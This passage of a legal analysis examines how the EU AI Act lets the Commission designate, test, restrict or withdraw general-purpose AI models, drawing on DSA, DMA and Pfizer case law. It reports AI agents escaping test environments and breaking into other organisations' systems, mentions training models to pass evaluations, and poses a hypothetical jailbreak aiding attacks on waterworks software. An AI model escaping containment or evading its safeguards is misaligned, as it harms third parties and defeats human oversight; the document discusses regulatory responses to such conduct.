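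The Commission must then connect the evidence to the criteria in its stated reasons. The model is below the threshold, and its size and training computation count against designation, so the Commission has to explain why the model's capabilities or reach outweigh these factors. It cannot simply attach the panel's alert, just as it could not reuse its 1981 wording about microscopes. In the Marketplace case, the General Court found the Commission's reasons partly "hypothetical and incomplete", and held that neither Meta nor the judges could tell why the service still qualified after the change.

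The customs rules required equivalence to be established "for certain". The AI Act contains no such phrase and aims at a high level of protection, so the Commission does not have to meet that standard. A well-supported judgment that the model is on a par with the most advanced models should be enough, even if some specialists would place it slightly below them.

### Is designation a precautionary measure?

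A provider can keep selling a model after the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk, so one could argue that the precautionary principle has no role until the Commission tries to stop the sales.

Designating a model as posing systemic risk does not ban it, but the resulting duties are precautionary in the sense that they cost money and apply before anyone has shown that the model will hurt somebody. The titanium dioxide classification did not ban the pigment either, yet the courts annulled it because the experts had not shown that they had considered how its particles clump.

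A better reason for doubt is that the legislature has already taken most of the precautionary decision. It decided that models with certain capabilities or a certain impact deserve closer attention, and the Commission only has to determine whether a particular model is one of them. In *Pfizer*'s terms, the criteria mostly concern hazard and exposure, and Article 51 does not require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Equivalent capabilities or impact are enough. A provider could argue that the Commission must prove a risk because Article 52 refers to a model "presenting systemic risks", but Article 51 defines what the Commission has to find.

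Requiring a full risk assessment before designation would also be impractical. The provider of a designated model has to evaluate it and assess its risks. If the Commission needed the results of that work first, it could rarely designate a model unless the provider had already done the work voluntarily.

An assessment "as thorough as circumstances allow" can be fairly short for a designation, provided it covers the Annex XIII criteria. Whether designation counts as precautionary matters mainly when two competent teams disagree about whether the model matches its larger rivals, and even then the Commission must consider both results.

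### Can a number replace an examination?

The duty of careful examination applies when an institution makes a decision. When a model crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations and its provider raises no objection, the Commission makes no decision about that model, so the provider has no individual examination to criticise and could only challenge the rule that sets the threshold.

Two companies tried something similar under the DSA, which places extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own goods and lets partners sell on its site. Only the partners' sales make it an online platform. Zalando counted about 30 million relevant users, according to heise online's *Classification as VLOP*, while the Commission counted all 83 million. On 3 September 2025 the General Court ruled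 for the Commission. Gazette.ie's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* reports that Zalando could not tell which users had seen its partners' offers, so the Commission could treat all of them as having done so. The court also rejected Zalando's arguments about legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality.

Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that the DSA's criteria for designating its shop were unlawful, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2026). The General Court dismissed its action on 19 November 2025. The consumer organisation BEUC (2025), which intervened on the Commission's side, says the court accepted that the law could interfere with Amazon's fundamental rights but found the interference justified. Both companies said they would appeal.

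These rulings suggest that the legislature may impose duties on companies above a numerical threshold without showing that each of them is dangerous. The Zalando ruling also suggests that gaps in a company's own records can count against it. If an AI provider could not separate the computation used to train its model from the computation used for abandoned experiments, the Commission might be entitled to count both.

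But the number of users directly measures a platform's reach, whereas training computation is only indirect evidence of what a model can do. A company can waste computation on bad data, and a better training method can produce the same capabilities with less. Recital 111 says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated risk. Article 51 says that the Commission *shall* adjust the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The longer 10^25 stays in place while models improve, the easier it becomes for a provider to argue that the Commission has neglected this duty. I doubt that a court would set the threshold aside for that reason alone, since "when necessary" gives the Commission a lot of discretion.

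The other difference is that a provider can contest the AI Act's presumption by showing, under Article 52, that its model poses no systemic risk. After losing in court, Zalando made that argument about its business model (Brandstätter, 2025, *Zalando to appeal court judgement on EU digital service law categorization*), but it does not exempt a platform above the DSA's threshold from designation. The AI Act still provides for an individual examination, but only if the provider asks for it and brings evidence.

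### What ByteDance had to show

The DMA works in a similar way, which makes *ByteDance* the closest precedent. The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if the company and its service exceed certain thresholds, including a market value of €75 billion and 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022. ByteDance accepted that it exceeded enough of the thresholds to trigger the presumption, but argued that the presumption was wrong in its case because most of its market value came from China, its EU turnover was low, and TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Google.

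On 17 July 2024 the General Court dismissed the action. It held that the company bears the burden of proof and must undermine the presumptions with a "high degree of plausibility" (paragraph 71), so mere doubts are not enough. The judges were not persuaded that TikTok was still a mere challenger, because it had grown to half the size of Facebook and Instagram in a few years. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024) adds that the Commission made some errors in assessing the arguments, but that these did not make the decision unlawful.

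The court also held that the Commission may not dismiss an argument merely because it contains no figures, provided the argument relates directly to a presumption. And the Commission may not read the list of permitted arguments so narrowly that nobody could rebut the presumption (paragraph 50). Even with the thresholds, the Commission must assess the circumstances of each case individually.

ByteDance appealed (C-627/24 P). *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that Advocate General Biondi advised the Court of Justice on 15 October 2026 to dismiss the appeal. Biondi kept the standard of proof and said that the arguments needed to meet it must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". He also thought that the Commission must open a market investigation before rejecting such arguments, although the DMA provides only that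 it "may" do so. His opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the Court.

Schrepel, a competition law scholar, is critical. He searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" in only one, the ruling against ByteDance. In competition cases, the authority must prove its case, and the company can produce evidence later. Because the DMA was designed to work differently, he does not call the opinion wrong. Still, a standard from one judgment about one law is a fairly weak guide to another law.

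### How the AI Act's wording differs

| | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Company size and numbers of users | More than 10^25 training operations |
| Can the company rebut it? | No, it can only dispute the count | Yes, exceptionally | Yes, exceptionally |
| What must its arguments do? | Not applicable | "Manifestly" call the presumption into question | "Demonstrate" that the model poses no systemic risk |
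| What can follow good arguments? | Not applicable | A market investigation | The model loses the status |

The AI Act leaves out the word "manifestly", on which the General Court based much of its high standard. But a provider has to *demonstrate* that its model poses no systemic risk, which sounds harder than calling a presumption into question. ByteDance only had to do enough to obtain an investigation, whereas an AI provider apparently has to prove its case in full in its first submission.

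A literal reading of Article 52 would require something close to the impossible proof that Pfizer complained about. If the Commission required such proof, no provider could rebut the presumption, a result the General Court has rejected under the DMA. The courts are more likely to accept a convincing case that the model lacks the capabilities that make the leading models dangerous.

Suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train a model, but the training data is badly prepared. Outside evaluators get full access, try hard to bring out the model's abilities and find that it trails much smaller models at everything they test. This evidence is directly about the capabilities that the threshold is supposed to predict. The Commission could reject it if the evaluators had missed something important, but not just because the model is above the threshold.

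Another company, whose model was trained with 10^26 operations and has some of the best scores in the world, might argue that filters in its app block dangerous requests. That argument is much weaker, because Article 52 refers to the specific characteristics *of the model*, and the same model may have no filters outside the app. Complaining that the duties burden a young challenger would work no better. ByteDance made that complaint, and the General Court held that the Commission could disregard it because it did not address any of the presumptions.

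Timing may cause more trouble than the standard of proof. Both laws allow the company to present its arguments *with* its notification, and the General Court refused to consider a figure that ByteDance had not submitted during the Commission's procedure. An AI provider may have to notify while its model is still in training, when there is nothing to test. It would be unreasonable to hold the provider to the arguments it made then. The Marketplace ruling supports a more flexible reading, since the Commission has to decide on the facts at the time of its decision. The provider should state in its notification that test results will follow, and send them before the Commission decides.

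A provider that loses before the Commission will find the courts slow. ByteDance failed to get its designation suspended, and judgment took eight months even under an expedited procedure. Meta waited almost three years to win its case over Marketplace, and the Commission had already removed the service's gatekeeper status a year earlier (Euronews, *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission*, 2026). Few AI models stay near the front of the field for that long. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but one whose rebuttal has failed has no such express right, so it should put its best evidence into the first attempt.

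## Restricting or withdrawing a model

A designated model stays on sale, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to have a general-purpose AI model taken off the EU market. The AI Act lists the enforcement powers in the order the AI Office would normally need them: written questions (Article 91), tests of the model (Article 92) and measures (Article 93).

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes the AI Office's technical compliance dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough. The Office may also start a structured dialogue, a more formal exchange about a model's testing and safeguards, before using any of the three powers, but it is not required to.

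### Questions and tests

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider for its documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send such a request, but it must give good reasons. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, at least a third of the panel's members must authorise this, which means 20 members of a full panel.

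Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office can do this to check compliance if the provider's answers to its questions were insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, even if it has asked no questions, but only if the model is already classified as posing systemic risk.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can demand access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and to everything the provider's own employees can access. It can also make the provider stop logging what the testers do, which stops the provider from studying the tests and training the model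 to pass them. But the provider then has no record of its own, so the Commission will have to keep a full record and show the provider enough of it to be able to comment.

Outside experts may carry out the evaluation. The Commission must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider may object to an expert who lacks independence or expertise. Under the regulation, the Commission may dismiss an expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that lack. The courts' test of objective impartiality is much easier for a company to meet, since the company need only show that a legitimate doubt remains. The Commission could therefore follow the regulation in keeping an expert and still lose in court because of doubts about that expert's impartiality.

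### Measures and their thresholds

*Article 93* of the AI Act lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". The first is compliance with basic duties, such as keeping documentation. The second is mitigation, such as better filters, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The third is restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it. In product law, withdrawal usually means ending further supply, while recall also covers what customers already have.

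The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request to restrict or withdraw a model. Despite its name, the request therefore has legal effects, and the provider should be able to challenge it in an annulment action.

The words "serious and substantiated concern" apply only to mitigation. On a literal reading, the Commission needs an evaluation and a well-founded concern before it can ask a provider for mitigation, such as a better filter, but needs neither to ask the provider to withdraw the model from the market.

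This partly makes sense, because a provider that refuses to let the AI Office test its model should not escape a restriction for lack of an evaluation, and in an emergency there may be no time for one. But neither reason explains why the Commission should need less cause for concern before taking the harsher measure. A court would probably address this through the principle of proportionality. If the Commission restricts a model because it is dangerous, it should have to show at least as much concern as it would need to require mitigation, though the evidence could come from sources other than a completed evaluation.

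The provider of a model with systemic risk can try to avoid a restriction or withdrawal by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make the commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. It can reopen closed proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if the Commission relied on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

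The duty of careful examination also applies to accepting a provider's offer. A promise to detect all misuse within minutes may be no more realistic than the spray-drift assumption in the cypermethrin case. But hardly anyone could challenge the acceptance in court, because the provider has what it asked for and a worried citizen will usually lack standing.

### Ten working days

The AI Act takes some of the provider's procedural rights from a law for national inspectors of products such as toys and machinery. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes these rights as a safeguard that applies where the Act has no more specific rule.

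Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires an authority to state the exact grounds for its decision, send the decision to the company without delay and explain how to challenge it. Before deciding, the authority must give the company at least ten working days to be heard. It can decide without a hearing only if urgency makes a hearing impossible, on grounds of health, safety or another public interest that the legislation protects. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the decision promptly.

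"Not possible" is a demanding condition. If the Commission cannot wait two weeks, it may still be able to send the provider its main test results on Monday and ask for comments by Tuesday evening. Even a day would let the provider point out, for example, if the testers had used an old version of the model.

### Fines and restrictions in court

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, but it can restrict a model without finding fault.

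The procedure for fines is much more detailed. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, and disclose every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts may see more of the file, but not the internal documents of the scientific panel or the AI Board. The implementing regulation has no comparable rules for restrictions, so a provider facing one would have to rely on the ten working days and on its Charter right to see the file.

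For many companies, a restriction would be more serious than a fine. A provider with an annual turnover of €10 billion, a quarter of it from the EU, could be fined at most €300 million, but would lose €1.25 billion in revenue if it could not sell in the EU for six months.

The court also has more power over a fine than over a restriction. Article 101 gives it unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. If it thinks that €200 million was too much for a first offence, it can reduce the fine to €80 million. With a restriction, it can only review whether the decision was lawful. If it thinks that the Commission should have restricted one feature instead of the whole model, it can annul all or part of the decision, but it cannot impose a narrower restriction itself.

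A provider that wants to contest a restriction should do so within the two-month deadline. If it misses the deadline and is later fined for ignoring the restriction, it probably can't challenge the fine by arguing that the restriction was unlawful.

### The first inquiries

The first public test of these powers concerns incidents from the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' systems. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, OpenAI disclosed a breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed attacks on three organisations.

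By early September the Commission had sent its first known requests for information to selected developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright as the subjects. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not name the recipients, but said the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. That is a fair reason for treating companies differently, provided the dialogue covered the same questions as the requests.

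On 9 October Virkkunen opened a special scientific panel meeting that the Commission had convened to discuss incidents of loss of control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). She told the panel that the requests covered, among other things, whether providers run their models in environments the models cannot escape (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Five days later she said in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". She again named no companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office had found that the documents the two companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient.

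On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December the Commission had not announced a finding against either company. Formal proceedings would mean that the Commission was considering a fine, but it can request a measure under Article 93 without opening them.

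### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover what happened. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, quotes Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25* confirms that this includes testing meant to lead to a product.

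Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays two opposing views that Euronews collected. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

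Scannell's reading is better for a model that the provider had not yet released. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". An agent that breaks into a European company's server has an effect in the Union, but nobody has placed it on the market there. The comparison with a virus is a good argument for a rule that covers such effects, but it does not show that the legislature adopted one.

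Apollo Research argues that the Act may start to apply earlier than Scannell suggests, once a company releases a system internally or someone uses its output in the EU. On this reading, the Act could cover a company that lets an unreleased model write its software. The argument is less useful for bringing a security test under the Act, because it still counts as a test even if it goes badly wrong.

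Two limits on the exemption matter more in practice. It covers only testing before a model is on the market, so a provider could hardly rely on it for tests of a model it was already selling. It also exempts the testing from the Act's duties without making the results secret or irrelevant. If a model breaks out of a test in June and goes on sale in September, the provider must then assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks, and an assessment that left out the June breakout would be plainly inadequate.

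Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory has the same difficulty as the official's. The Commission would have a stronger case if it examined how the company dealt with the incident once the model was on sale. The exemption is therefore a much better defence against a fine for the escape than against a restriction on a model that customers can already use.

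### An urgent restriction

In a hypothetical case, a provider sells a model that already has systemic-risk status. Three million people in the EU use it through an app, and 40,000 business customers connect their own software to it through an API (an interface between programs). Intruders break into the software that controls the pumps at two waterworks in different member states, but nobody is hurt. The same week, a researcher shows the AI Office how to get around the model's safeguards and make it attack this kind of software.

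The Office's testers and an engineer who knows waterworks try the method on copies of the software. It works in seven of ten attempts through the API and in none of ten through the app, which has extra filters. If the method worked equally well through both, all seven successes would fall on the API side only about once in 650 times. The ten failures do not prove that the app is safe, since a method with a success rate as high as 26 percent would still fail ten times in a row one time in twenty.

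The provider promises a fix in 12 days. It adds that attackers can get similar help elsewhere. The Commission wants to act tomorrow.

There are two possible legal bases for restricting or withdrawing a model. The Commission can request a restriction under Article 93 of the AI Act, or it can order interim measures under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To order interim measures, the Commission must show urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and make a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the provider has infringed the Act.

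The interim order is the riskier choice, although it looks like the natural one in an emergency, because a model can be dangerous even if its provider has followed every rule. Here the Commission might find an infringement if the provider's risk assessment had ignored control software, but it would find one less easily if the provider had tested for such attacks and missed one technique.

The power to make an interim order also appears only in a regulation that the Commission itself adopted. The AI Act let the Commission lay down "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings about fines, whereas the Digital Services Act and EU competition legislation themselves give the Commission the power to order interim measures. A provider could argue that a power to ban a product is more than a detailed arrangement. The Commission could reply that it had only described how to use Article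 93 urgently, and the courts have not yet settled the point. Article 93 is the safer basis, also because Article 101 expressly provides for fines when a provider ignores an Article 93 measure but does not mention interim orders.

### What the file must contain

*Pfizer* requires an assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow, and here the circumstances allow about three days of work.

| Step | Needed before acting | Can wait |
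|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Records of the 20 attempts, the versions tested and the testers' qualifications | Tests of every other way around the safeguards |
| Hazard characterisation | The engineer's account of what an intruder could do to the water supply, and a quick comparison with other tools | A full trial of how much the model helps attackers |
| Appraisal of exposure | Who can use the API, whether the method is public, and any misuse visible in the provider's logs | An estimate of how many people will try |
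| Risk characterisation | A reasoned judgment, including the doubts and any disagreement | A numerical probability |

The file should also state what risk the Commission refuses to accept, for example that a widely available tool could let an unskilled person interrupt a town's water supply. It should contain the provider's comments or explain why there was no time to obtain them.

The Commission does not have to prove that the intruders at the two waterworks used this model. If it does not know whether they did, it should say so and rely on the tests. It can act without an alert from the scientific panel, though it would be wise to consult a member who knows this kind of software. The implementing regulation lets it appoint panel members as experts without a call for candidates.

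The AI Office cannot leave out evidence that it could easily have obtained. If the provider could have searched its logs in an afternoon and the Office never asked it to, the assessment was less thorough than the circumstances allowed. The Office also needs to answer the claim about other tools, because restricting one product may protect nobody if three rivals do the same thing just as well.

The AI Office should also check that it consulted the Board before the tests. If it did not, it could argue that its testers only used the product as any customer might, and that this was not an evaluation under Article 92. A short message to the Board beforehand would make that argument unnecessary.

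### Choosing the lesser measure

The Commission would have to consider at least these options before withdrawing the whole model:

- an immediate filter against the known method, even a crude one that also blocks some harmless requests;
- a pause in API access for customers whose identity the provider has not checked;
- a pause in all API access until the fix works;
- withdrawal of both the API and the app.

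A crude filter is the least onerous measure, but if the testers get around it within an hour, the Commission can reject it and record why. Pausing the whole API would affect 40,000 customers, about 1.3 percent of the number of app users. On this evidence a court might well accept the pause, but it would probably find withdrawing the app disproportionate unless the testers got past the app's filters.

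Under the fipronil ruling, the Commission must also consider the effects of the pause. Some of the 40,000 customers may be hospitals or the waterworks' own security teams. The Commission could exempt them or give them a day to switch to another model.

If anyone could download the model's weights, a recall would not reach the copies already downloaded. The Commission could still stop the official downloads, but it would have to explain how much good that would do.

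### How long the restriction can last

The law, including the implementing regulation, does not limit how long an interim measure may last. Article 18 requires a prompt review if the provider was not heard beforehand. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, an interim measure must apply for a specified period, which the Commission can renew.

The Commission would still be wise to limit any restriction to a fixed period. Suppose it pauses the API for three weeks, hears the provider within the first few days, and tests the fix when it arrives on day 12. If the fix works, the Commission no longer has a reason for the restriction. If it fails, the Commission can renew the pause, but it will need to examine the facts again, which an open-ended restriction would not require.

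### Asking the court to suspend a restriction

An annulment action does not suspend the measure the company is challenging. To suspend it, the company has to ask the court's president for interim relief, a temporary order that applies until the judgment. The European Court of Justice's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v Commission* (1996), about the British government's attempt to suspend the ban on its beef exports, lists the conditions. The applicant must have a prima facie case and face serious and irreparable harm, and the balance of interests must favour suspension. The Court refused to suspend the ban.

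On 30 June 1999 the president of the Court of First Instance also refused to suspend the ban on Pfizer's and Alpharma's antibiotics. He ruled that economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health, according to the court's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999). The court required Alpharma to prove that it would suffer serious and irreparable damage before the main judgment. Pfizer appealed, but the European Court of Justice left the ban in place in its order of 18 November, *Pfizer Animal Health SA and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (1999).

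For the same reason, an AI provider would find it difficult to meet the condition of irreparable harm. Courts normally regard lost money as reparable, unless the loss threatens the company's survival, because the company can claim damages later. This reasoning favours the institutions, since such claims seldom succeed. The provider could answer that its model will be obsolete before the judgment, so winning the case will not bring back its customers. This argument is stronger for an AI model than it was for a long-established antibiotic. But ByteDance failed to have its gatekeeper designation suspended, which suggests that a fast-moving market is not enough to prove irreparable harm.

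Even a provider that proves irreparable harm may lose on the balance of interests, since few judges will want to restore access to an API that might help someone attack a waterworks. But in *Laboratoires Pharmaceutiques Trenker SA v Commission of the European Communities*, about one of the slimming drugs, the president of the Court of First Instance held that merely citing public health is not enough to tip that balance. The Commission contested this reasoning before the European Court of Justice in a related appeal, *Commission of the European Communities v Cambridge Healthcare Supplies Ltd* (2001), so a provider should not treat it as settled. This reasoning would help a provider most where restricting the model could also harm health, for example because doctors rely on it.

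A provider might do better to ask for partial relief, such as permission to serve customers whose identity it has checked. In very urgent cases the president can suspend a measure before the other side has replied. In 1999, however, the president refused to suspend the ban more than six months after the Council had adopted it, and the judgments took another three years.

### Too slow, or too easy?

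If officials must consult a board, find experts, hear the provider, compare measures and record everything, the damage may happen before they finish. The AI Office is also small for its job. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that only 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic give this objection only weak support, because the case law explains little of the delay. The companies disclosed the incidents in the summer, and the Commission was still reading their answers in December. But the Commission had no power to demand answers until August, it prefers dialogue, and it has not publicly proposed a measure that would need a risk assessment. Having more staff would probably have saved more time than weakening the duties.

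In a real emergency, *Pfizer* allows the Commission a fair amount of flexibility, and Article 18 allows the hearing to be held after the measure is taken. In the invented case, the Commission could pause the API within a week of the researcher's visit. It would still have to try the method on the actual product, and that test would also show which customers to cut off.

The opposite fear is that restricting a model will be too easy. Article 93 sets no express threshold for restrictions, the provider may get no hearing beforehand, and a court will probably neither suspend the measure nor rule on it in time. A nervous official could then end a model's commercial life with a decision that the courts annul two years later.

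Under *Pfizer*, the Commission cannot lawfully restrict a model on conjecture alone, however urgent the matter. A restriction would rest on conjecture if the only evidence were a popular video claiming that the model could poison a city's water, and nobody had tried to repeat what it showed. Once there is some respectable evidence, though, urgency weakens the provider's protection further by excusing gaps in the evidence.

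The allowance for urgent action therefore justifies acting before the evidence is complete, but it is a poor guide to when an institution must re-examine that evidence. The Council gave itself two years to re-examine the antibiotics ban, which is longer than most AI models stay competitive. The most useful protection for an AI provider may be the Article 18 requirement to review an urgent decision "promptly", but the EU courts have apparently never had to interpret that word in a case about an AI model.
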